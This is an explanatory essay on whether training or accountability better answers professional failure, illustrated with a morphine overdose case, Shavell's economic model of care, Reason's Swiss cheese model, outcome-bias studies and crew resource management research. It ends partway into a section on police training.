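# Training or accountability: how to respond to professional failure, and what safety research alone can do at AI developers

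## Two responses to professional failure and how each is meant to work

Professional failure means harm, or a serious risk of it, that arises when skilled work falls short of what the work required. Two long-established responses are training and accountability. Training makes people more able through teaching, practice and testing. Accountability makes someone answer for the harm, whether that is the person who did the work, a manager, or the organisation that employs them. Each response is based on an assumption about why the failure happened, and does little if that assumption is false.

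Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 mg of morphine for a small child, and the nurse gives 5 mg. The child stops breathing and the emergency team revives her. If the hospital treats the error as a problem of ability, it will send the nurse on a course in dose calculation, have her work through prescriptions on a simulated ward, and test her before she gives opioids to children again. It will open disciplinary proceedings if it sees a problem of conduct. The professional regulator may also suspend the nurse, the parents may sue her or the hospital, and in a serious enough case a prosecutor may bring charges. The ward keeps two strengths of morphine side by side in a drawer, and neither response changes that. Moving one of them would be system redesign, a change to equipment, procedures or staffing that makes one person's error less likely or less harmful.

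### Terms

Training means organised teaching and practice for people; fitting an AI model to data is called model training. Experience is what a person gains by doing the job, whether or not anyone planned it or told her how her decisions turned out. Evaluation means testing or scoring how well a person, a team or an AI system performs. A test measures ability without necessarily raising it, and becomes a form of accountability only when the score has consequences.

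Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a consequence. Liability, which is narrower, is a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo punishment for it. Under a negligence rule, people must pay only if they failed to take the care that a reasonable person in their position would have taken. Under strict liability, they must pay however careful they were. Deterrence is the extra care people take because they expect a penalty.

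A person can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for how she made it, and one can easily be good when the other is bad. Suppose the nurse made every required check, but the pharmacy had mislabelled the ampoule. She followed a sound process and still has a bad outcome to answer for. A colleague who skipped the checks and happened to pick the right ampoule has a good outcome despite a poor process.

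Whether process or outcome accountability produces better judgement seems to depend on the task. In three studies where people made judgements from several cues, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, but not on complex ones. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that outcome accountability worked better in a ten-month tournament in which people forecast political events. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the averaged forecasts of the group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the group accountable for its reasoning and 0.30 for the group accountable for both. Accountable forecasters also beat forecasters who answered to nobody, but that comparison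 is weaker because the researchers recruited the unaccountable group separately and gave it no training.

The forecasting result may not apply directly to a hospital. The forecasters held accountable for accuracy were scored about three times a month, but a nurse may go years without giving a patient a serious overdose, so she and anyone judging her can learn very little from her outcomes.

### The person approach and the system approach

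Most later writing on error in medicine starts from a distinction drawn by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes a person approach, which attributes an accident to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of the people closest to it, and a system approach. The system approach starts from the assumption that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and involves looking for the conditions that provoked an error or kept it from being caught.

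Reason lists retraining among the methods of the person approach, along with disciplinary measures and the threat of litigation. On his account, a hospital that argues over whether to retrain the nurse or discipline her has already made the more important decision, which is to aim its response at her, and that decision may be wrong.

He describes an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. In the morphine case, the slices might be the pharmacy's label, the second nurse's check and the dose limit on the infusion pump. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm usually follows only when holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, fatigue or an alarm that nobody trusts, result from earlier decisions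 by designers, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Managers can find and fix latent conditions before anyone gets hurt, but it is hard to foresee what form the next active failure will take.

Reason distinguishes slips, mistakes and violations as types of unsafe act. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes his definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", which can happen in two ways.

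- In a slip, the plan is right and the action goes astray. The nurse knows the dose is 0.5 mg and her hand closes on the wrong ampoule. (Where memory fails and she leaves out a step, Reason speaks of a lapse.)
- In a mistake, the action goes as planned and the plan is wrong. She misunderstands the unit conversion and carefully draws up the amount she calculated.
- In a violation, she departs from a procedure knowingly. The ward requires a second nurse to check every opioid, and she goes ahead alone because her colleague is at lunch.

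A course in dose calculation could prevent the mistake. It would do little to prevent the slip, since the nurse already knew what the course teaches, and it would not obviously prevent the violation. A penalty might prevent the violation, at least if a second nurse was available to ask. Real cases are harder to sort this way than invented ones.

Reason accepts that people are sometimes to blame. He calls some unsafe acts egregious, and he wants a just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness but not honest error, so that people report what went wrong. He bases his case for leniency partly on a figure from a 1997 article by Marx, that some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance "were judged as blameless". Reason does not say how many lapses there were or how they were judged, so the figure is better evidence that most were blameless than it is for any exact share. His models of success,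 which include nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, come from research that picked organisations for their good records. Such research can describe what safe organisations do, but without a comparison it cannot establish that those habits made them safe.

He sees value in training. He counts inexperience among his latent conditions, and he praises organisations that rehearse failures and train their workforce to recognise and recover from errors. But he distrusts retraining one person after the event as a substitute for asking why the defences failed.

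### The economic model of care

Reason spends little time on the person who could have been more careful and chose to save the effort. Economists of accident law begin with that person. In their standard model, she chooses a level of care that costs her *x*, counting time and effort as well as money. The chance of harm, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If the harm happens, the loss is *L*. The best level of care for everyone taken together is the one that makes

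*x + p(x)L*

as small as possible. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School sets out the model (with *h* where this formula has *L*) in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and credits the basic results to a 1973 article by Brown. A small example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) has a loss of 100:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
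| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best because moving up from none costs 3 and saves 5, while going on to high care costs another 3 and saves only 2. The best level of care therefore allows some accidents that more care would prevent, a conclusion that many people dislike when the loss is a child's life. They can put a much larger number on *L*, which makes high care best without changing the method.

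The person at the bedside may not bear the whole loss. If her share is *s*, she minimises *x + s·p(x)L*. When *s* is zero, she takes no care, because it costs her something and brings her no benefit. When *s* is one, as under strict liability, her costs equal the total in the table and she chooses moderate care. With these numbers, she switches from no care to moderate care once she bears more than 60% of the loss. A negligence rule also leads her to choose moderate care if courts set that as the required standard, because she then spends 3 and owes nothing, whereas spending nothing leaves her with an expected bill of 15.

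Liability raises *s*, the share of the loss that the person responsible bears. That share can be above zero even without a court. Most nurses would be horrified to injure a child, and that horror counts as part of the loss. A manager deciding whether a penalty will add anything should ask how much of the loss the person already feels.

Training works on *p*. It lowers the chance of harm at a given level of care, and sometimes it makes care effective that was useless before. To see this, extend Shavell's example with a nurse who never learned to convert the units. Her chance of causing harm is 20% however careful she is, because checking a wrong method twice gives the same wrong answer twice. Let a course move her onto the figures in the table above. Four cases follow:

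| | She bears none of the loss | She bears all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | No care, total 20 | No care, total 20 |
| Has the skill | No care, total 15 | Moderate care, total 13 |

In the top row, a penalty moves money from her to the family but doesn't reduce the risk. Her choices cost 20, 23 and 26 if she bears the full loss, and 60, 63 and 66 if a court triples it, so taking no extra care is always cheapest. In the bottom row, she knows how to do the work but is saving effort. Another course would teach her nothing, but liability cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Training without liability still lowers the total from 20 to 15, so it is worth having if it costs less than 5 per operation. If she also has a reason to use what she learned, it is worth up to 7.

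The top row holds only if her skill is fixed. Over a longer period, she could pay for a course herself or refuse the task, and a large enough penalty would push her to do one or the other. Her employer can act sooner. Shavell gives the example of a firm that won't let an employee transport hazardous waste without first taking a training course, because the firm must pay for harm its workers cause. So a penalty that is useless against the nurse may lead to training if it falls on the hospital.

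Slips fit the model badly, because the model treats care as something people choose. Shavell concedes that a driver cannot control every lapse of attention or sneeze, and that a doctor cannot act with all the care she intends for every patient on every visit. Courts, however, look at the particular moment. They also misjudge what they see. To show the effect he changes the example slightly, so that high care costs 5 and brings the risk down to 9%, and supposes that courts misread a person's care by one level 33% of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. The person's own expected costs are then:

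- 9.3 with no care, since she wrongly escapes liability 38% of the time;
- 6.3 with moderate care, which is 3 for the care and 3.3 for the risk that a court mistakes it for none;
- 5.45 with high care.

She chooses high care, although the total cost to everyone is 14 at that level and 13 at the moderate level. Shavell illustrates this with a doctor who has listened properly to a patient's heart but orders an electrocardiogram anyway, because a court can verify the test. This is defensive practice, which means doing or avoiding something to lower the risk of blame rather than to help the patient. The result need not hold if courts overestimate people's care often enough (by one level about 59% of the time in this example), because careless people would then escape liability so often that taking no care would leave them as well off as taking high care.

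### When liability works better than regulation

The state can regulate by setting requirements before any harm occurs, such as a licence, a compulsory course or a two-person check. Much compulsory training comes from regulation, so the choice between a training requirement and a right to sue is partly a choice between regulation and liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

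One factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability works better when the people doing the work understand its dangers and the cost of avoiding them better than officials do, because it lets them choose the precautions. A ward sister knows which hour of the night shift is dangerous. She is less likely to know about a drug interaction that turns up once in every few hundred hospitals, and a central authority may know more about it.

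The effect of liability also depends on whether the injurer can pay. Shavell describes a firm with assets of $100,000 whose pollution could do $1 million of damage. The firm can lose at most a tenth of what the damage would cost, so liability gives it much too little reason to take care. A nurse whose error leaves a child needing lifelong treatment is in the same position, which is a large part of the case for making the employer liable.

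Liability also works only if someone brings a claim, and patients often cannot tell an overdose from the course of an illness. In a later dictionary entry, *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell's remedy is to set damages at *L/q*, where *L* is the harm and *q* is the chance that the injurer is held liable. If one injury in four leads to payment, the award should be four times the harm. But larger awards are more likely to exceed what the injurer can pay.

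Liability is also expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other administrative costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But liability costs money only when harm has occurred, while inspectors and examiners must be paid every year, so lawsuits may still be cheaper for a danger that rarely materialises.

These conditions seldom all favor the same response. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge and liability is weaker when some victims don't sue and some awards go unpaid. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give court error as another reason to regulate. Unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity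 as well as careless activity. Setting a safety standard in advance, and reducing or removing liability for those who meet it, can reduce that risk.

All of this is theory. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for, but not to measure how strongly real doctors or firms respond. In 2002, Shavell called the empirical work on liability and accidents "somewhat limited".

### Why scale matters

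The sums so far are for one operation. If people carry out *z* operations, the total cost of care and expected harm is *z(x + p(x)L)*, and which response makes sense depends on *z*.

A negligence rule doesn't discourage careful people from doing more of a risky activity, which weakens it as a restraint. In Shavell's first example, someone who always takes moderate care spends 3 each time and owes no damages, while victims bear the remaining expected loss of 10. Under strict liability she would bear the full 13, which gives her a reason to limit how much she does as well as to take care.

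A problem that matters at scale can also be too rare for any individual to notice. Suppose a tenfold overdose happens once in 100,000 doses. A nurse who gives 5,000 doses a year can expect one in twenty years, so she will probably conclude from experience that her habits are safe. A health service that gives 10 million doses a year can expect a hundred overdoses annually. Now suppose that a better infusion pump costs 500,000 to develop and halves the risk, and that each overdose causes a loss of 50,000. The pump saves 0.25 per dose, so it pays for itself after 2 million doses, which the health service gives in under three months. No single ward would give enough doses to recover the cost.

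That calculation treats errors as independent. A wrong entry in the pump's drug library would cause the same overdose on every ward until somebody noticed, however well trained and conscientious the nurses were.

AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, face a similar question, and their systems may repeat one fault across millions of uses. They can respond to failures with more safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing, understanding and monitoring them. Whether that is enough depends on how many failures happen because nobody yet knows how to prevent them, rather than because companies have too little reason to take precautions they already know how to take.

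## Working out what kind of failure occurred

Before choosing a response to a professional failure, someone has to find out what kind of failure it was. The person may have lacked a skill, made a slip or broken a rule, or the job may have been set up so that almost anyone could have failed. An investigator can distinguish these cases by working through four questions.

### Four questions, in order

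The investigator starts with what the person knew at the time. For the nurse who gave a child ten times the prescribed dose of morphine, that means reconstructing what she could see at the drawer: how the doctor wrote the prescription, what the labels looked like, and who else was on the ward. The investigator leaves out anything learned later, including that the child stopped breathing.

The next step is to consider whether someone else with similar qualifications and experience would have been likely to behave differently. If not, blaming the individual achieves nothing. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) credits this substitution test to Neil Johnston.

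The exact wording of the test matters for slips. Suppose nurses pick up the wrong ampoule once in every 1,000 visits to that drawer. A colleague would almost certainly have picked up the right one, so on Johnston's wording the nurse fails the test, as would anyone else who made that slip. Reason also suggests asking her peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error. This version works better for slips because honest nurses would say no.

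If the nurse broke a rule, the investigator needs to know whether she did so knowingly and whether she could have followed it. For example, she could follow a rule that a second nurse must check every opioid if a colleague was sitting at the desk, but not if she was the only nurse on shift. Some shortcuts become so routine that people no longer decide to take them, and Vietnam Airlines' version of these tests includes a check on whether the behaviour had become part of "local working practices".

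Finally, investigators should ask who set the conditions. Somebody chose to keep both strengths of morphine in one drawer, and somebody approved the rota. The same questions apply to them, including whether the ward manager knew about earlier mix-ups and whether another manager with the same budget would have left the drawer as it was. Reason wants investigators to judge each unsafe act separately, so clearing the nurse doesn't clear the manager.

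### A case taken through Reason's decision tree

Reason arranges similar questions into a decision tree for judging how far someone is to blame, though he puts rule-breaking before the substitution test. One of his examples is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people in London in 1988. His case goes through the tree like this:

1. Did he intend the harm? No, which rules out sabotage.
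2. Had he taken drink or unauthorised drugs? Nothing in Reason's account suggests it.
3. Was he knowingly breaking a safe procedure? Apparently not. He had largely taught himself the job and picked up bad habits, because nobody had trained or supervised him properly.
4. Would a comparable technician have done the same? Reason thinks not, so he fails the substitution test.
5. Did he lack training or experience, or was he the wrong choice for the job? He lacked training, so Reason classes the act as a largely blameless error induced by the system.

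The answer to question 4 depends on whom we imagine in his place. A well-trained technician would have wired the equipment properly, but another self-taught one might not have. He comes out largely blameless with either comparison. If he himself had been well trained, the same wiring would have counted as a possible negligent error.

If someone passes the substitution test, Reason then asks whether they have a history of unsafe acts. He treats such a history as a sign that the person needs coaching or a different job, not as proof of blame.

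A case from Nairobi shows a weakness in the tree. In 1975, the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 misheard an instruction to descend to 7,500 feet as 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew saw the ground a little over 200 feet beneath them, and the captain reacted in time. The co-pilot was taking unauthorised tapeworm drugs that can cause drowsiness, so Reason classes the case as substance abuse with mitigation. But that branch ends before the substitution test, so nobody using the tree would ask whether a healthy co-pilot might also have misheard the instruction.

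Reason would impose severe sanctions for sabotage and for the dangerous use of drink or drugs. He puts possible recklessness or negligence in a "grey area" that calls for careful judgement.

### What each finding implies

| Finding | Response that fits |
|---|---|
| The person lacked a skill the job requires | Teach it, and find out why she was doing the job without it |
| Competent colleagues could have made the same error | Redesign the task, or train everyone if they all lack the skill |
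| She broke a rule that she could not have followed | Change the rule or the staffing, which usually means going to management |
| She knowingly took an unjustifiable risk and had a workable alternative | Sanction her |
| Her error was blameless, but she makes many more slips than her colleagues | Offer coaching or different work |
| A manager knew about the hazard and left it there | Put the same four questions to the manager |

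One accident can call for several of these responses. The nurse may need a reprimand for skipping a check she could easily have made, and the drawer still needs reorganizing. Reason argues for sanctions partly as protection, because the people a reckless worker is most likely to hurt are often her colleagues.

### How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Investigators nearly always know the outcome of the decision they are judging, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from influencing their conclusions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The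 students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times.

Across all the matched cases, students rated the decision 0.70 higher on average when it turned out well. The researchers asked eight of them afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, and the other was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

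Another experiment used simple gambles, in which the students could not suspect that the decision-maker knew something they didn't. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his choice lower if the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

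The medical experiment had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, found the same bias.

Professionals judging their own field make the same error. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases of patients injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. More severe injuries led to significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

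Some of that shift might be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, and an anaesthetist reading a summary may suspect that a permanent injury reflects something the summary leaves out. But a colleague under review can then pass or fail for the same care, depending on how the patient recovers. Every case involved some injury, so Caplan and colleagues could not test how reviewers would have rated the care if nobody had been hurt. That comparison might have shown a wider gap.

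The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. PSNet, a patient safety website run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends this and having an independent panel assess the process of care. Hiding the outcome is hard after a death that everyone has heard about. Even when the outcome is removed from the file, reviewers can guess that something went wrong, so a hospital should also include some files from cases that ended well.

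### Whether a few people cause most failures

Many people suspect that a small number of bad practitioners cause most of the harm. If they are right, much of the diagnosis can wait until those practitioners have gone. The best-known evidence is *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 66,426 malpractice payments on behalf of 54,099 US physicians from 2005 through 2014. About 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the paid claims. PSNet describes a similar concentration in patient complaints in Australia.

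Removing that 1% before 2005 would have left 68% of the claims, and nobody could have done it, because only the later claims showed who they were. Regulators have to rely on past records. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compares paid claims against 881,876 US physicians in 2009–2013 with claims against the same physicians in 2014–2018, and its figures can be used to work out how well relying on past records would work.

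Suppose regulators had removed the worst 1% of physicians at the end of 2013: all 5,403 with at least two paid claims, plus about 3,400 picked at random from the 34,512 with one. This group accounted for between 6% and 9% of the claims in the next five years. (We can only give a range because the published counts group together everyone with three or more later claims.) More than 90% of the claims would therefore have remained, even if the doctors who took over their patients never had a claim. Of the 5,403 physicians with at least two claims, 74% had no paid claim in the next five years.

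Bad luck also produces some concentration. Studdert, Spittal and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, counted 68,956 paid claims over 13 years among 480,894 physicians, an average of *m* = 0.143 each. If every physician faced the same risk and claims arrived at random, the share of physicians with exactly *k* claims would be

*e*<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

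Specialty adds to the effect. Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that, among physicians with a paid claim, neurosurgeons had four times the risk of another compared with psychiatrists. To illustrate how much such a difference could matter, suppose that a fifth of physicians work in specialties with four times the claim rate of the rest, and that claims still arrive at random within each group.

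| | Actual | Chance alone | Chance and specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with 2 or more claims | 10,841 | about 4,500 | about 6,300 |
| Physicians with 3 or more | 2,974 | about 210 | about 610 |
| Physicians with 5 or more | 449 | fewer than 1 | about 4 |
| Share of claims from the 1% with most claims | 21% | 14% | 15% |

So chance alone would give the unluckiest 1% about two thirds of the share that the top 1% really had. It can't explain the 449 physicians with five or more claims, and neither can specialty in this example. (The top 1% have a smaller share here than in the 2016 study at least partly because this cohort leaves out physicians who billed for very few services.)

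Specialty does not explain the pattern in real data either. Hyman and colleagues found that Illinois physicians with one earlier claim were 3.1 times as likely to have a later one as those with none in high-risk specialties, and 4.2 times as likely in other specialties. They had no data on how many patients each physician saw and could not tell whether some took on riskier patients. They also could not separate poor technical skill from a poor bedside manner, which also attracts claims. Few medical errors lead to a claim, so these physicians' share of the harm could be quite different from their share of payments.

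Repeated claims are therefore a good reason to investigate someone, but the investigator still has to find out what is wrong. Hyman and colleagues suggest voluntary courses after one paid claim. After three or more, they would consider closer supervision, counselling on communication or refresher training. They think an extreme record could justify investigating whether the physician should keep her licence.

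### Who draws the line

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether someone was reckless. In *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), the English judge Lord Denning ruled that some jobs demand so much skill, and carry such high stakes, that one failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. Reason objects that every pilot will fall short at some point, so under Denning's rule they should all lose their jobs. British Airways told its crews that it would consider discipline over a reported incident only if, "in the Company's opinion", no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have acted that way. This lets the airline judge conduct in conditions it helped create.

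Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, doubts that a better definition would settle such disputes. In his view, recklessness is a judgment rather than a fact an investigator can discover. Somebody has to decide what "reasonable" or "prudent" means in the case at hand, so the result depends on who has the authority to decide. A manager who ignored complaints about the drawer has an interest in finding the nurse reckless, while colleagues who skip the same check have an interest in clearing her. A prosecutor may know little about how a ward runs at night.

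Dekker's objection is strongest in Reason's grey area, since almost anyone would blame a pilot who flew drunk. If an organisation declines to draw a line, a court or a regulator may draw one instead. The organisation can decide before an accident who will judge, and keep the managers responsible for the conditions off the panel. Nurses from another hospital would know the work without having to defend their own habits. They would still be prone to outcome bias, as Caplan's anaesthetists were, so they should judge the nurse's conduct before learning what happened to the child.

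## Training people and counting on their experience

An employer can teach people a skill they lack or wait for them to learn it on the job. Airlines long relied on both, with flying lessons at the start of a pilot's career and accumulated hours after that. They began to teach something else after a crash in which the captain had more than 27,000 flying hours.

### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump. Not all of the lights that confirm the gear is locked came on. The captain circled at 5,000 feet for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people on board died.

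The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the flight's final hour in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began to circle and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for about an hour. The gauges were accurate. At about 17:50, with 5,000 pounds left, the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer warned him that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain still planned to land at 18:05 with 4,000 pounds, although fifteen minutes' flying would leave less than 2,000. Shortly after 18:06, the first officer told him they were losing an engine, and the captain asked why.

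On paper, the captain was skilled and experienced. He had flown 27,000 hours and had passed his last proficiency check less than four months before the crash. But nobody on the flight deck was specifically assigned to watch the fuel, and the other two crew members raised it too mildly to break his concentration on the landing gear. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests in its account of the crash, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, that his much greater experience may have made them less likely to question him, which would have weakened one of the plane's safeguards against error.

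It was also not the first crash of its kind. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet had flown into the Florida Everglades while preoccupied with a landing gear light, and 101 people died. Two qualified crews had now failed in much the same way, which points to a skill that the whole profession lacked. The NTSB recommended teaching captains "participative management" and teaching the rest of the crew to be assertive. (It also asked regulators to watch for fuel gauges that look alike but use different scales, which is a matter for system redesign.)

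### What crews practise

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in communication, decision making and leadership. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces it back to a workshop NASA held for airlines in 1979 on its research into crashes. That research put most of the human error in air crashes down to failures in these skills.

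United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981 and modelled it on a course for business managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management style and played games such as "Lost on the Moon", in which they ranked supplies by their importance for survival. Some pilots called it charm school. Later courses dealt more directly with flying. Crews learned how to brief one another before a flight, keep track of the situation, manage stress, and stop small errors from building into a disaster. Some airlines added these practices to their checklists.

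The most realistic practice takes place in a simulator, where a crew flies a complete trip together and deals with whatever goes wrong. An instructor could reproduce the Portland gear fault and see whether the captain assigns someone to watch the fuel, and whether the first officer says "we must land by six o'clock" or only asks what the gauge shows. Airlines that joined a voluntary FAA scheme, which began in 1990, gained more freedom to design their training but had to give all crews both CRM and this kind of simulator practice.

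### Attitudes, behaviour and accidents

A course can succeed at one level without succeeding at the next. Trainees may like it without learning from it, learn from it without behaving differently at work, or behave differently without having fewer accidents.

The evidence for CRM training is stronger on whether trainees like it than on whether it improves safety. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training in aviation and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. The review could not establish whether it made flying safer. The follow-up review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees again liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the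 effect on safety was still unknown. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but there was still too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

Favourable survey answers are weak evidence that people approve of their training, let alone that it works. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) analysed 51,570 survey responses from US Navy and Marine Corps aviators. About 83% agreed that the programme was helping to improve performance and safety. But 85% of answers across all the survey's questions were just as favourable, so the aviators may have been in the habit of agreeing.

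Behaviour is a better measure, provided that someone observes it under ordinary conditions. A crew may coordinate well in a simulator with an examiner watching, then stop doing so on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues therefore rely most on audits in which observers ride along on normal flights and nobody's licence is at risk. These audits showed that behaviour improved when airlines combined the course with simulator practice and refreshers, but that many pilots still ignored some of what they had learned. For example, pilots were taught to switch to manual flight when they were busy instead of reprogramming the computer, and many didn't. Attitudes slipped back within a few years at the airlines surveyed, even with refreshers. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected the whole idea. Their colleagues knew who they were, and remedial training had little effect on them.

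Accidents would be the best measure, but they are too rare. Suppose serious accidents happen once in a million flights and CRM halves that rate. One airline trains its crews in CRM, another does not, and each makes a million flights a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to wait for about 45 accidents at the airline without CRM and 23 at the one with it. That would take 45 years. By then, both airlines would have replaced all their pilots and most of their aircraft.

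The Navy has more accidents to count because its flying is more dangerous. O'Connor and colleagues examined 238 serious fighter and helicopter mishaps from 1997 to 2007, 69% of which involved at least one failure of crew coordination. The rate did not change significantly over the eleven years. But the study had no untrained group, so it could only have detected a change in the training's effect. All naval aviators had been receiving the training since before the period began, and the Navy hardly changed the course after 1999. The flat rate therefore doesn't show that the training failed, since the rate would have been just as flat if CRM had been preventing a steady third of mishaps throughout.

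There is good evidence that CRM changes what crews do, at least for a while, but no direct proof that it prevents crashes. It is still reasonable to train crews in it, because investigators have found that some crews died because they lacked the behaviour it teaches.

### Training measured by what happens to patients

Deaths among surgical patients are common enough for researchers to count. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, adapted CRM for its operating theatres. Team members learned to challenge one another over risks, and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. The programme's leaders write on AHRQ PSNet that they also interviewed each hospital's team every quarter for a year to coach it and check its progress.

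*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had gone through the programme with 34 that had not yet done so, in a sample of 182,409 operations. Annual mortality fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others.

The comparison is less clear than it looks because the trained hospitals started with higher mortality. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The order of training was not random, and as Paddock reported in Medical News Today, the hospitals with the greatest need may have gone first. Hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway. In the programme's favour, Neily and colleagues still found a steeper fall in the trained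 hospitals when they matched them with similar ones, and mortality fell further the longer a hospital had taken part. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, also found fewer complications, but they used data from the same programme, so their study was not an independent test.

The Veterans programme trained staff, but it also changed the routine of the operating theatre, since teams used checklists to guide their briefings. The effect of the training therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the new routine.

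From 2000, all the maternity staff at a hospital in Bristol, England, used a mannequin to practise the manoeuvres for shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder sticks behind the mother's pelvis. Staff have a few minutes to free the shoulder, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves of the baby's arm. Shoulder dystocia happened in about 2% of births there, so a midwife who attends 50 births a year would see it roughly once a year.

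Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training*, compared the four years before the training with four years after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births with shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 |
| Staff moved the mother's legs into the recommended position | 29% | 87% |
| Baby injured | 30 (9.3%) | 6 (2.3%) |

This compares one hospital before and after the training, and obstetric practice may have been improving anyway. The middle row makes the result persuasive. Staff began to do the specific thing they had practised, and the specific injury it should prevent became rarer.

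The same approach did less well on a larger scale. Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran a trial in 12 Scottish maternity units, which began a broader course of emergency drills from the Bristol group at randomly assigned times. The course made no detectable difference to the number of full-term babies born in poor condition. Many of those babies are in poor condition for reasons that drills don't address, and staff in each unit had to organise the local training themselves. A hospital that buys the course should not count on matching Bristol's results, though the trial does not refute them.

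O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, found the same pattern in acute hospital care as in aviation. Across 20 studies, the training had large effects on knowledge and behaviour, but there was not enough evidence to show that patients did better.

### Police, drivers and workers

Two American police forces have run unusually good tests of training. In both, researchers randomized the order in which units took the course, so units still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

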